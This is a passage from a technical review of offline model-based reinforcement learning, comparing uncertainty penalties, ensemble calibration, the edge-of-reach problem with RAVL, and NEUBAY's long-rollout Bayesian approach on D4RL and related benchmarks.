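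The factor grows along the rollout for another reason. The released evaluation code averages the five predictions after each step and feeds that average back to every head. All the heads therefore start each step from the same state, and their spread at step 100 reflects only their disagreement over that one step. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. This closed about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale, as if the ratio of error to spread had fallen from 16 to 2.

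In the code that trains policies, each imagined robot instead follows one head, and Singh didn't test the disagreement in those rollouts. So the factor of 31 applies to the evaluation code and may not hold during policy training.

Singh also tried correcting the disagreement after training, with a separate multiplier for each rollout length. When the multipliers were fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, one-sigma coverage came within ten percentage points of 68% at all six lengths. Two-sigma coverage at 100 steps was 84% instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. The released model may have been trained on these episodes. When Singh's own models were tested on episodes outside their training data, the multipliers worked in only 72 of 180 checks, even though coverage at 100 steps averaged 67%.

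Even a good multiplier would come from recorded behaviour. An offline policy is likely to behave differently, and the right multiplier for that new behaviour is unknown. Singh's measurements also cover only one robot trotting on flat ground. They don't show how much the wrong sizes harm a policy, though in those of Singh's simulators where the heads disagreed more, the same penalty weight made policies end their imagined episodes immediately.

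### Estimates that need no ensemble

*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) replaces the ensemble with a single *autoregressive* model, which predicts the numbers in the next state one at a time, taking the earlier predictions into account. If a robot's state contains both the sine and the cosine of a joint angle, the model can learn that one largely determines the other. The penalty is the model's predicted standard deviation.

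Benechehab and colleagues measured calibration by checking how often the true value fell below each percentile of the prediction. For example, it should fall below the tenth percentile 10% of the time. On Hopper's medium data, the largest gap between the expected and actual shares was 5.6 percentage points for the autoregressive model and 23.3 for an ensemble. The ensemble's uncertainty was too large, the opposite of Singh's finding. They suggest that each network's predicted variance already matched its error, so adding the disagreement between networks made the total too wide. The ANYmal penalty uses only the disagreement, so the two results don't conflict.

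Benechehab and colleagues compared the autoregressive model with an ensemble, using MOPO's algorithm. They tested only Hopper, trained three policies per dataset, and kept the version of each policy with the best real return. The autoregressive model scored 67.0 on the medium data and the ensemble 14.1. On medium-expert, the scores were 64.2 and 32.1, and on random data they were nearly equal. However, their ensemble seems to have been a weak baseline. The tuned ensembles of Lu and colleagues scored 69.3 on medium and 105.8 on medium-expert, although on an older version of the datasets. A single calibrated model can work, but these scores don't show that it beats a well-tuned ensemble.

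The autoregressive model was worse at long predictions. On the random data, it explained about 50% of the variation in the state after ten steps, against 94% for the ensemble, but its policies scored about the same as the ensemble's. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that soft actor-critic's performance depends on the model's one-step errors, since the algorithm learns from single transitions.

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, estimate uncertainty by searching the dataset. They join the state, action and predicted next state into one list of numbers, find the most similar recorded transition, and compute

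u = log(1 + distance to that transition)

An exact match gives 0 and a distance of 1 gives 0.69. They compared this estimate with others on rollouts of policies trained without a penalty, and measured the error by replaying each imagined step in the real environment, much as Lu and colleagues had. Across 15 datasets, SUMO's estimate had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the error, versus 0.70 for MOPO's and 0.71 for MOReL's.

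This can be reconciled with the finding that good penalties follow the model's error more than distance from the data, because SUMO's search includes the predicted next state as well as the state and action. When Qiao and colleagues left out the next state, the average correlation on six datasets fell from 0.83 to 0.63. MOPO's estimate averaged 0.69 on the same six. The next state probably helps because a bad prediction often produces a transition unlike any recorded one, even if the state and action are familiar.

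Putting SUMO's estimate into MOPO raised the average score from 59.7 to 69.3, with improvements on 11 of the 15 datasets. In MOBILE, which already scored 85.6, it added only 2.6 points. The search becomes computationally demanding as the dataset and the number of state variables grow. Like COMBO's rule, SUMO penalises correct predictions about new behaviour.

### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the networks make. Suppose the true value is 10 and three networks predict 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1. They nearly agree, and they are all wrong by about 2. An identity in *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) makes the limitation exact:

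(ensemble mean − truth)² = average (member − truth)² − average (member − ensemble mean)²

In the example, this is 4 = 4.0067 − 0.0067. We can calculate only the last term without knowing the true value, and it would still be 0.0067 if the true value were 12, which would make the ensemble's average exactly right.

Networks can share an error because they are all too simple for the task. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, fitted networks of different sizes to 5,000 points on a curve made of a straight line and two sine waves. The large networks fitted the curve, and their disagreement was low on the data and high outside it. The smaller ones couldn't fit it everywhere, and their disagreement didn't show where they were wrong. More data wouldn't help, because the networks would only agree more closely on the same poor fit.

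The network's predicted variance did show these errors within the range of the data, which supports MOPO's use of predicted noise. Regularisation, which keeps a network's fit simple, can have the same effect as a small network. In an example in *Position* (2025), regularisation pulled a whole ensemble away from the true curve, and disagreement stayed low while the predicted noise rose.

Networks can also share an error because their data contained nothing to correct it. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A fixed, pretrained vision network turned each camera image into numbers, and three separately trained predictors estimated the numbers for the next image. Khan and Šiljak then made the floor slippery partway through, so the block kept sliding after a push. The error in the block's predicted position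 rose to 2.79 times normal, while disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times normal. A change in the lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal.

To find out why, they replaced the earlier images in the model's input with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence that the block was sliding. The predictions hardly changed. Friction had been the same throughout the training data, and the block had moved only when pushed, so training did little to make the predictors use its motion. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help, since each member would still ignore the motion, but they haven't tested this. They say that training with several levels of friction would probably fix this case, but that the next change might be in something else that was constant in the training data.

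MOPO's proof does not cover the slippery floor, because the proof assumes that the policy will run in the environment that produced the data. That assumption also fails when a robot's gripper wears down or its load changes.

Disagreement can also fade during a rollout while the environment stays the same. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Dreamer family, which compress camera images into a small internal state and predict how it changes. They started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted position kept growing. The imagined states had drifted back towards those common in training, where the predictors agree, though the real robot would have been somewhere else. The predicted rewards were also too high on average,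 probably because the robot was doing well in the familiar states.

A penalty based on disagreement would shrink along such a rollout as the prediction got worse. This doesn't happen in every image-based model. In the block-pushing model, disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, but it became worse at ranking errors. Its correlation with the error fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by the fifteenth.

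The difference between the predicted image features and those that actually followed did rise on the slippery floor, to 2.08 times its normal level. A robot can calculate this difference only after it has acted, so the difference can't be used as a penalty on imagined steps.

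## Do the penalties work because they stop model exploitation?

An uncertainty estimate can miss some errors and still lead to a better policy, and the practical case for MOPO is based on its scores. In 2020, Yu and colleagues compared it with MBPO, which has no penalty, on twelve D4RL datasets, and the penalty usually helped. A later experiment with a perfect model suggests that, on some of these tasks, the penalty helped mainly for a reason unrelated to model errors.

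### The original results

MOPO scored higher than MBPO on eleven of the twelve datasets, and its average was 36.7 compared with 23.5. The score rose from 4.9 to 28.0 on Hopper's medium data and from 9.7 to 63.3 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, but it fell from 56.0 to 23.7 on Hopper's medium-expert data. Results varied so much between training runs that about half of the eleven gains could be due to chance. On two datasets, the penalty also wasn't the only difference, because MOPO used one-step rollouts and MBPO used five-step ones.

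On the two tasks that require behaviour missing from the data, MOPO raised the average return from 2,971 to 4,017 for the jumping HalfCheetah and from 14 to 2,531 for the ant running at 30 degrees. MOPO's averages exceeded the returns of the best episodes in the data, which were 1,809 and 2,312 under the new rewards.

This ability had limits. A penalty can keep a policy away from bad predictions, but it can't make up for information missing from the data. At 45 degrees the ant earned 2,571, while the best recorded episode earned 3,169. At 60 degrees it earned 841, less than half of the best recorded return, and at 90 degrees its return was negative.

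Yu and colleagues then varied the penalty. In one version, they used the model's true error, the actual distance between the predicted and real next states, which they could obtain from the simulator on two of the tasks. The table gives average returns, not normalised scores:

| Version | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium-replay | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
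| MOPO's penalty | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| True error as the penalty | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |
| MOPO with no penalty | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| MBPO | 5,598 | 1,022 | 2,971 | 14 |

On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, removing MOPO's penalty left the average return unchanged, so its lead over MBPO there must come from something else. The penalty did make the results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation between runs from 429 to 35. On the jumping task, MOPO without the penalty should behave almost identically to MBPO, but it averaged −981 while MBPO averaged 2,971. Neither average is reliable, because the standard deviation for MOPO without the penalty was 5,625. The ant task gives the clearest evidence for the penalty, because MBPO and MOPO without the penalty both failed completely.

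Replacing MOPO's error estimate with the true model error in the penalty raised the return by 9% on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data and lowered it slightly on the jumping task. The estimate was therefore nearly as useful as the true error. This fits the idea that the penalty works by stopping model exploitation, but doesn't establish it. Model errors tend to be larger away from the data, so penalizing them also keeps the policy closer to the data, which could help for reasons other than preventing exploitation.

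### What happens with a perfect model?

If model errors were the only problem, a perfect model would need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the benchmark's true dynamics. They kept the rest of the procedure, including short rollouts from recorded states. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so they set every uncertainty penalty to zero. MOPO and MOBILE then become the same algorithm. The table compares its normalised scores with those of MOBILE in a learned model:

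| Dataset | Learned model, MOBILE's penalty | True dynamics, zero penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 |
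| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

Making the model perfect reduced the average score from 96.7 to 38.5. On five of the six Hopper and Walker2d datasets, the policy's score fell by more than 80%. HalfCheetah was much less affected, so Sims and colleagues' description of a complete failure fits only most of the benchmark.

They also mixed the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions, using the Walker2d medium-expert dataset. MOPO failed as the mixture became more accurate, even though they tried penalty weights from 1 to 200.

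### The edge of reach

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to where the rollouts stop. Picture a robot in a corridor that can move up to one metre per step. The dataset covers positions from 0 to 10 metres, and each rollout starts at a recorded position and lasts three steps. One rollout goes from 10 to 11, then to 12, then to 13. The algorithm stores it as three transitions:

| Stored transition | Value that training updates | Value used in the target |
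|---|---|---|
| 10 → 11 | Q at 10 | Q at 11 |
| 11 → 12 | Q at 11 | Q at 12 |
| 12 → 13 | Q at 12 | Q at 13 |

Training uses the value at 13 but never updates it, because no policy can get from the data to 13 in fewer than three steps, and the rollout ends after three steps. Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. Position 11 is not edge-of-reach. A rollout from 8 may end there, but a rollout from 10 passes through it on the first step, so its value does get updated.

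Suppose every step gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, so the true value of every position is 100. If the value network rates position 13 at 500, the target for position 12 is 1 + 0.99 × 500 = 496. The value of position 11 then moves towards 492, and that of position 10 towards 488. These values are almost five times their true size, even though the model has predicted every movement and reward correctly.

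Sims and colleagues prove that an error in the value of a rollout's last state shrinks only by a factor of γ for each step back. With γ at 0.99, about 95% of the error remains after five steps and 37% after 100, so longer rollouts rely less on that unchecked value.

The error can also grow. The policy favours overestimated values, just as it favours a model's optimistic errors. One network produces all the values, so raising the value at 12 can also raise the value at 13, which then raises the next target for 12. The policy starts heading for the edge, and the algorithm collects more transitions that end there. Sims and colleagues call this "bootstrapping from the void".

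Offline methods without a model have a similar problem, because their targets may use the value of an action in a state where nobody tried it. A model lets the policy try any action in the states it passes through, but not in the state where the rollout stops.

### Evidence from the benchmarks and a toy problem

A policy can look much better than it is because it exploits false rewards or because of edge-of-reach states. To tell these causes apart, Sims and colleagues ran the method without a penalty in a learned model and compared its value estimates with the rewards it received. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the estimates rose past 10¹⁰. With γ at 0.99, a return of 10¹⁰ requires a reward of about 10⁸ per step, but the average predicted reward was 3.96, the same as the true one. The predicted and true rewards were also close on HalfCheetah's medium data (4.89 and 5.01) and Hopper's medium-replay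 data (2.37 and 2.44).

The model was therefore not predicting enormous rewards for the policy, which rules out the simplest kind of exploitation as the cause of the exploding values. Model error could still contribute in other ways, since a wrong prediction can also put the robot in an impossible position, and training never corrects the estimated value of that position. The failures with true dynamics are needed to show that values can explode without any model error.

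Sims and colleagues then built a problem in which they could correct the edge-of-reach states directly. A point moves on a plane, and its next position is its current position plus the action. Rollouts start inside a square and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. The algorithm uses the true dynamics, so the short rollouts are the only difference from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to move toward states it had never visited, and by about round 160 it was reaching edge-of-reach states. Its value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy's behavior was unrelated to the reward. When Sims and colleagues corrected the values at these states and changed nothing else, the policy learned the task, even though the corrections affected only 0.4% of the states seen in training.

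This is strong evidence that a few untrained values can ruin a policy, at least in a problem designed to contain them. The benchmark robots are harder to analyse, because their states are continuous and a rollout almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Whether a value is untrained therefore depends on how well the network generalises from similar states. For models with random outcomes, Sims and colleagues relax their definition of edge-of-reach states to include those that earlier steps are very unlikely to visit.

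### RAVL: pessimism about values

Their remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), drops the penalty on model uncertainty and trains several value networks instead. Each network learns from the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

target = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_N(s′, a′))

Where training has updated the values many times, the networks mostly agree, and taking the minimum changes little. If three networks give 98, 100 and 101, the target uses 98. At the edge of reach, no training has made the networks agree, so they might give 40, 150 and 500, and the target uses 40. Soft actor-critic normally has two value networks. RAVL uses ten on most datasets and thirty on one, with an extra training term that keeps them from becoming too alike.

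Sims and colleagues took RAVL's minimum and extra term from EDAC, which uses no dynamics model. In EDAC, the networks tend to disagree about any action unlike the recorded ones, so the policy has to stay near the recorded behaviour. RAVL trains the networks on imagined steps that include the policy's own actions, so the minimum mostly affects states at the edge, and the policy can move further from the recorded behaviour. On HalfCheetah's medium data, RAVL scored 78.7 and EDAC 65.9.

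With true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets in the earlier table, against 38.5 for the method with no protection. With a learned model, it averaged 93.8 on the same datasets. Over all twelve datasets, including the random data, it averaged 77.3, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for MOPO. Yu and colleagues used older versions of the datasets, so their 36.7 can't be compared with the 70.3. Like the designers of earlier methods, Sims and colleagues tuned several settings for each dataset.

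RAVL's score with a learned model is the best evidence that edge-of-reach states matter more than model errors on this benchmark. RAVL has no term for model uncertainty, yet it came close to the best method that has one. But taking the minimum over its value networks may also reduce model exploitation by accident, because the networks may also disagree where a model error sends a rollout somewhere unusual. Sims and colleagues say the reverse about MOPO, that its penalty was meant for model errors but was actually dealing with untrained values.

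They support that claim by comparing MOPO's penalty with the spread between RAVL's value networks. The correlation was 0.49 on Hopper's medium-replay data, 0.43 on Walker2d's medium-expert data and 0.27 on HalfCheetah's medium data. Even at the highest correlation, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. MOPO's penalty could therefore help with edge-of-reach states, but it is a crude way of finding them.

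On tasks where the policy sees camera images, Sims and colleagues kept the older penalty for model disagreement alongside RAVL because it improved performance. The combination averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for an existing method based on Dreamer. They acknowledge that the learned models for the main benchmark are unusually accurate, and that other tasks may have both problems.

### Where model errors still matter

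The experiment with true dynamics shows that short rollouts with bootstrapped values can fail without any model error, but not that every failure with a learned model has this cause. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, training with the true dynamics and no penalty scored 84.9, so edge-of-reach states can't have hurt performance much there. MBPO, which uses a learned model and also has no penalty, had scored 9.7. The two results come from different code and dataset versions, but they suggest that model error was the larger problem in this case.

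The result also doesn't carry over easily to MOReL, although Sims and colleagues include it among the methods that reduce to the same algorithm. MOReL uses much longer rollouts than MOPO, so the two would still be very different without their penalties. Even with long rollouts, the real return could fall quickly when Kidambi and colleagues removed HALT.

A policy can exploit a learned model even when training uses no value function. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their Doom controller with an evolutionary search that scored each candidate on complete games simulated by the learned model, and the controller still learned to make fireballs vanish. The exploit could not have come from a bad estimate of future reward at the end of a short rollout, because the search used no such estimate.

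On-policy methods such as PPO fall between these cases. PPO favours actions that turned out better than expected in fresh rollouts, rather than searching for the action with the highest learned value. With rollouts as long as those for the ANYmal robot, an untrained value estimate at the end can still distort training, but most of the training signal comes from the model's predicted states and rewards. Better value estimates won't correct errors in those predictions.

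Later work supports both explanations. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* extends the proof by Sims and colleagues to policies that remember past observations, and tests the effect of rollout length in learned models. Its method, NEUBAY, has no penalty and stops a rollout when ensemble disagreement passes a threshold. Lowering this threshold from the highest disagreement in the dataset to the 90th percentile shortened the rollouts and reduced the average score on D4RL's locomotion tasks from 80.1 to 22.5. The value estimates far exceeded the returns the policies earned. Growing model error is an unlikely cause, since a lower threshold keeps rollouts where the models agree.

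Penalties could still help NEUBAY when its rollouts were long. On Hopper's medium data, adding one raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but even the best penalty weight made almost no difference on average across the datasets. The same work discusses ADM-v2, a 2026 method that runs the model for whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In ADM-v2, very long rollouts worked best with a strong penalty and could reduce performance with a weak one, as expected if model errors were building up.

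A more accurate learned model doesn't necessarily make these methods worse. When Chen and colleagues replaced the models in MOPO and MOBILE with ones trained by their own method, VIPO, and left the policy training unchanged, both methods performed better. The new models were still imperfect, so the penalties could still have an effect. The collapse with true dynamics depends on the penalty disappearing while nothing else controls the values at the edge.

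A perfect model can help when the algorithm keeps collecting real data. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) ran MBPO with one-step rollouts on the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots that uses MuJoCo. On several tasks, MBPO never improved on its random starting policy. Replacing its learned model with a perfect one made learning possible on those tasks, whereas the same change had ruined the offline methods. New data probably explains the difference, because once the policy has actually visited states at the edge, later rollouts can start from them. Model error still wasn't the whole problem, since in four of the six tasks tested, MBPO with a perfect model didn't consistently learn faster than soft actor-critic.

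The following year, in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, the same researchers (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) found a cause that neither explanation covers. They studied a task in which a simulated humanoid has to stand up. The model predicted rewards and state changes together, but their scales differed so much that it barely learned the rewards. It predicted values near zero even for recorded steps with much higher rewards, and the value function's estimates then became far too low. Predicting the change in state, as most of these models do, also made the model's predicted variance much larger than predicting the next state directly did.

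Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled each output separately and had the model predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone, but together they let MBPO outperform soft actor-critic on five of the seven tasks where it had previously failed. The same changes also fixed two related methods that filter, penalise or reject uncertain predictions, which had failed in the same way. In these cases the model predicted rewards that were too low, so the policy wasn't exploiting it, and a penalty could only have lowered the rewards further.

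## When does pessimism cost more than it saves?

A penalty can keep a policy from ever discovering that an untried action is better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* shows this with a two-armed bandit. In this problem, the state never changes, and the policy repeatedly picks one of two arms and receives a reward of 0 or 1. The first arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the recorded data contain no pulls of the second. When an ensemble of reward models is trained on this data, their predictions differ about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first.

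With a large enough penalty weight λ, the policy always picks the first arm, even if the second arm's true reward is much higher. A policy trained across the whole ensemble with no penalty learns to try the second arm briefly and then settle on the better one. Over 100 pulls, it collects slightly less reward than the penalised policy if the second arm is worse, and much more if it is better.

### Average case and worst case

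Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, formalised the aim behind the second policy. The max-min rule judges a policy by the worst plausible model. The *Bayesian* objective uses the average over plausible models, weighted by how probable each one is given the data:

choose π to maximise the average of J(π, M) over models M drawn from P(M | data)

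Suppose the second arm pays out either 10% or 90% of the time, and both are equally likely. Five pulls are enough to tell which in about 99% of cases. The expected rewards over 100 pulls are then:

| Policy | Second arm pays 10% | Second arm pays 90% | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first arm | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always the second arm | 10 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Try the second arm five times, then choose | 48 | 90 | 69 | 48 |

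The max-min rule selects the first policy over the third because it compares only worst cases, and the third scores 2 points lower in the bad case, though 40 points higher in the good one. The third policy has the higher average, but only because its choices depend on what happened earlier. Without memory, both arms have the same average.

In a single known environment, the best policy needs only the current state. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this is no longer true when the data are consistent with several environments, and that the best memoryless policy can then do much worse than one that adapts. In one of their examples, a policy has to leave a room with four doors, and a picture indicates which door is unlocked. A memoryless policy that misreads the picture keeps trying the same locked door for the rest of the episode, even if it was trained with pessimism, while a policy with memory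 tries another door.

A weakness of the Bayesian objective is that it needs probabilities for the plausible models, whereas the max-min rule needs only a list of them. The data contain no information about the second arm, so the spread of the ensemble's predictions there comes from the networks' random starting weights and the way they extrapolate. If nearly all of those predictions were too high or too low, their average would be misleading.

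### Long rollouts instead of a penalty

Earlier methods inspired by this objective mostly reintroduced pessimism in practice, through penalties, short rollouts or the lowest of several value estimates. NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", is designed to stay closer to the objective. It trains 128 dynamics models and keeps the best 100 to represent the range of plausible environments. It uses a single model for each rollout, whereas MBPO picks a new one at random at every imagined step. The whole rollout therefore follows the same dynamics, and early observations carry information about later ones. The policy and value function are recurrent networks that take in everything observed so far in the episode.

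Rollouts start from recorded states and end when ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. On 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

Ordinary dynamics models often break down over such distances. NEUBAY's models use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed overall size. This limits how much the predicted state can change in one step, so an imagined state can drift at most in proportion to the number of steps, rather than exponentially. The predictions can still be inaccurate. In tests on 18 combinations of training and test data, the largest errors exploded in 16 without layer normalisation and in none with it.

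Long rollouts also reduce the need for a penalty, because they discount the overestimated values of edge-of-reach states more heavily. If the value at the end of a rollout is 400 too high and γ is 0.99, that error adds 380 to the value estimate at the start of a five-step rollout, 31 with 256 steps, and about 2 with 512 steps. But longer rollouts also make the estimate depend more on predicted rewards, so the method works only if the model stays reasonably accurate for that long.

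NEUBAY's average score over the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets rose from 14.8 with a fixed rollout length of 3 steps to 24.8 with 10 steps and 70.6 with 256. It was 80.1 when rollout lengths were set by disagreement.

### How does it compare with pessimistic methods?

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* covers 33 datasets from four benchmarks. NeoRL uses the same simulated bodies as D4RL's locomotion tasks, but its data come from less varied behaviour. In Adroit, a robotic arm manipulates objects. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot navigates a maze and gets a reward only at the goal.

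| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a model |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 28.9 | 64.9 |

On D4RL locomotion, NEUBAY matches MOBILE and beats a tuned MOPO by about ten points. It is well behind on the other three benchmarks. It has the highest mean score on seven datasets, but only three of those leads are statistically significant. Its results also vary a lot between training runs, with a mean of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 28.5 on Hopper's random data.

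These scores come from separate papers with different amounts of training, so they can't isolate the effect of pessimism. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY is a cleaner test. Here the penalty is λ times the ensemble disagreement, divided by the average disagreement on the recorded data:

| λ | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit (3 datasets) | AntMaze (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
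| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

The Adroit and AntMaze columns leave out datasets on which NEUBAY scored near zero whatever its settings. The test also favours a penalty weight of zero, because it used the other settings that had worked best without a penalty. Even so, the damage on AntMaze is striking, probably because a policy in a maze gets no reward until it reaches the goal, so until then only the penalty distinguishes one route from another, and it favours staying where the data are dense.

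The D4RL averages hide large effects in both directions. On Hopper's medium data, a penalty weight of 0.2 nearly doubled the score, to 105.8, while weights of 0.04 and 1 gave only 52.2 and 74.0. On Walker2d's medium data, the same weight lowered the score from 106.4 to 77.9. Choosing the best of the five weights for each dataset would raise the D4RL average to 86.8, above that of the best pessimistic method. That figure is somewhat inflated, since it takes the highest of five noisy scores for each dataset, and nearly all of the gain comes from two Hopper datasets. But it suggests that a penalty can still help someone who knows which weight to use.

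### What does the memory contribute?

The argument for the Bayesian objective is that a policy can adapt, so removing the policy's memory should lower its scores. On AntMaze, the score fell from 43.2 to 1.3. On D4RL locomotion, the average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and it would have risen without one Hopper dataset. On NeoRL, the score rose slightly, from 64.7 to 66.8.

Most of NEUBAY's success on walking and running therefore doesn't come from adapting as the bandit policy does. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* suggests that these tasks have little uncertainty to resolve, and that a single observation may often be enough to identify the model. The benchmarks also test each policy in the environment that produced its data, so adaptation has few chances to help.

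### Is cutting a rollout a form of caution?

NEUBAY has no penalty, but it cuts a rollout short when disagreement among its models passes a threshold. This guards against model error without adding pessimism about the return, because the cut, unlike MOReL's HALT state, leaves the value estimate at the last state unchanged.

The method also works without the cut. Rollouts fixed at 256 steps regardless of disagreement still averaged 70.6 on D4RL locomotion.

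NEUBAY also has other protections against overestimating values. It trains ten value networks with REDQ, an algorithm that limits overestimation by using the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in each target. Replacing REDQ with standard soft actor-critic lowered the D4RL average from 80.1 to 70.3. On most datasets, recorded transitions also make up at least half of the weight in training, compared with 5% in MOPO, which limits how much the policy depends on the model. The phrase "without explicit conservatism" in the title is therefore accurate only in the narrow sense that NEUBAY never deliberately lowers an action's estimated value because it is uncertain.

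### Is pessimism the best rule in theory?

The guarantees for MOPO and the max-min rule show that pessimism does well when the data cover a good policy. They don't show that it beats every alternative. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied this in bandits where an algorithm sees a fixed dataset and must commit to one arm. Their rules pick the arm with the highest

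observed mean + α / √(number of recorded pulls)

A negative α is pessimistic, a positive one is optimistic, and zero ignores uncertainty. Suppose arm A has a mean of 0.6 over 100 pulls and arm B has a mean of 0.7 over 4. With α at −1, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.2, so the rule picks A. With α at 0 or 1, it picks B.

Judged by expected shortfall on the hardest possible problem, all these rules are equally good up to a logarithmic factor, provided α isn't too far from zero in either direction. On the hardest problems, the shortfall depends on the arm with the fewest pulls, which no rule can estimate well. No rule can be close to the best on every problem, either. For each rule, there are problems where its shortfall is many times that of a better-suited rule, and this ratio grows without limit as the dataset grows. Xiao and colleagues present these results as a challenge to earlier claims that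 pessimism is optimal.

They also find good reasons to prefer pessimism, which does well if the data cover at least one good arm thoroughly. Optimism does well only if the data cover every arm worse than some good one, so that it can rule those arms out. Pessimism's condition is usually easier to meet. With ten arms, of which a random five have plentiful data, the guarantee for pessimism is stronger at least 99.6% of the time. With two arms, neither rule has the advantage. In simulations, pessimism was also the best rule on a growing share of problems as the number of arms increased.

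Pessimism also does better than the other two rules under a different standard, which divides the shortfall by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value from the data. By that measure, pessimism is nearly optimal and the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse. The standard favours pessimism because it gives most weight to problems where the data contain a lot of information about the best action, which pessimism needs. Whether it is the right standard depends on who collected the data, since a log from a competent controller probably contains good actions but a log of random movements may not.

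In these bandits, the algorithm chooses once and gets no feedback, so the results don't cover the policy that tries the second arm five times. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that pessimism has a further drawback when a policy will keep learning after deployment. If offline training gives a useful action almost no probability, the policy will rarely try it in later training and may never discover that it is good. They accept that some pessimism may still be necessary, because value estimates tend to become too high without it. They also note that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether an offline policy improves through later experience, so there is little evidence on how large this drawback is.

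### Choosing the weight without the real environment

Most researchers tune the penalty weight λ by running candidate policies in the real environment. On a robot, this means testing policies trained with too small a penalty, which are the most likely to behave dangerously. NEUBAY has no λ, but its hyperparameters were still tuned this way. Its reported result for each D4RL locomotion dataset comes from whichever combination of five learning rates and three shares of real data did best in the real environment.

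Scoring the candidates by their predicted return in the learned model instead may favor the one that exploits the model most, which would often be the one with the smallest penalty. COMBO's offline rule has the opposite bias and tends to select the most pessimistic setting.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to avoid this by scoring candidates across many models drawn from the posterior. Its method SOReL uses the recorded data to tune and calibrate the models, then picks the policy's training settings by their predicted performance in rollouts from those models. A second method, TOReL, extends the procedure to other offline algorithms. The paper reports reliable performance estimates and much less tuning in the real environment, with no loss of performance. A candidate whose exploit works in only one model would score lower on average across the others. Like a penalty based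 on disagreement, this approach would still miss an error that all the models share.

Ni and colleagues mention work that lets a user adjust the degree of pessimism after training. The user could then start cautiously on the real machine and relax the setting if the policy behaves well.

### Collecting data where the model is unsure

If new data can be collected, uncertainty becomes a guide to what is worth trying. In *LOVE*, a method from Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, an ensemble predicts the return of a policy, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ across its members. One policy collects data and maximises

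μ + βσ

with a positive β. A second policy, for use on the task itself, maximises μ alone. A negative β would give a cautious policy like those of offline methods, so the same formula covers both exploration and avoidance. On control tasks with camera images, LOVE needed over 20% less data on average than the methods it was compared with.

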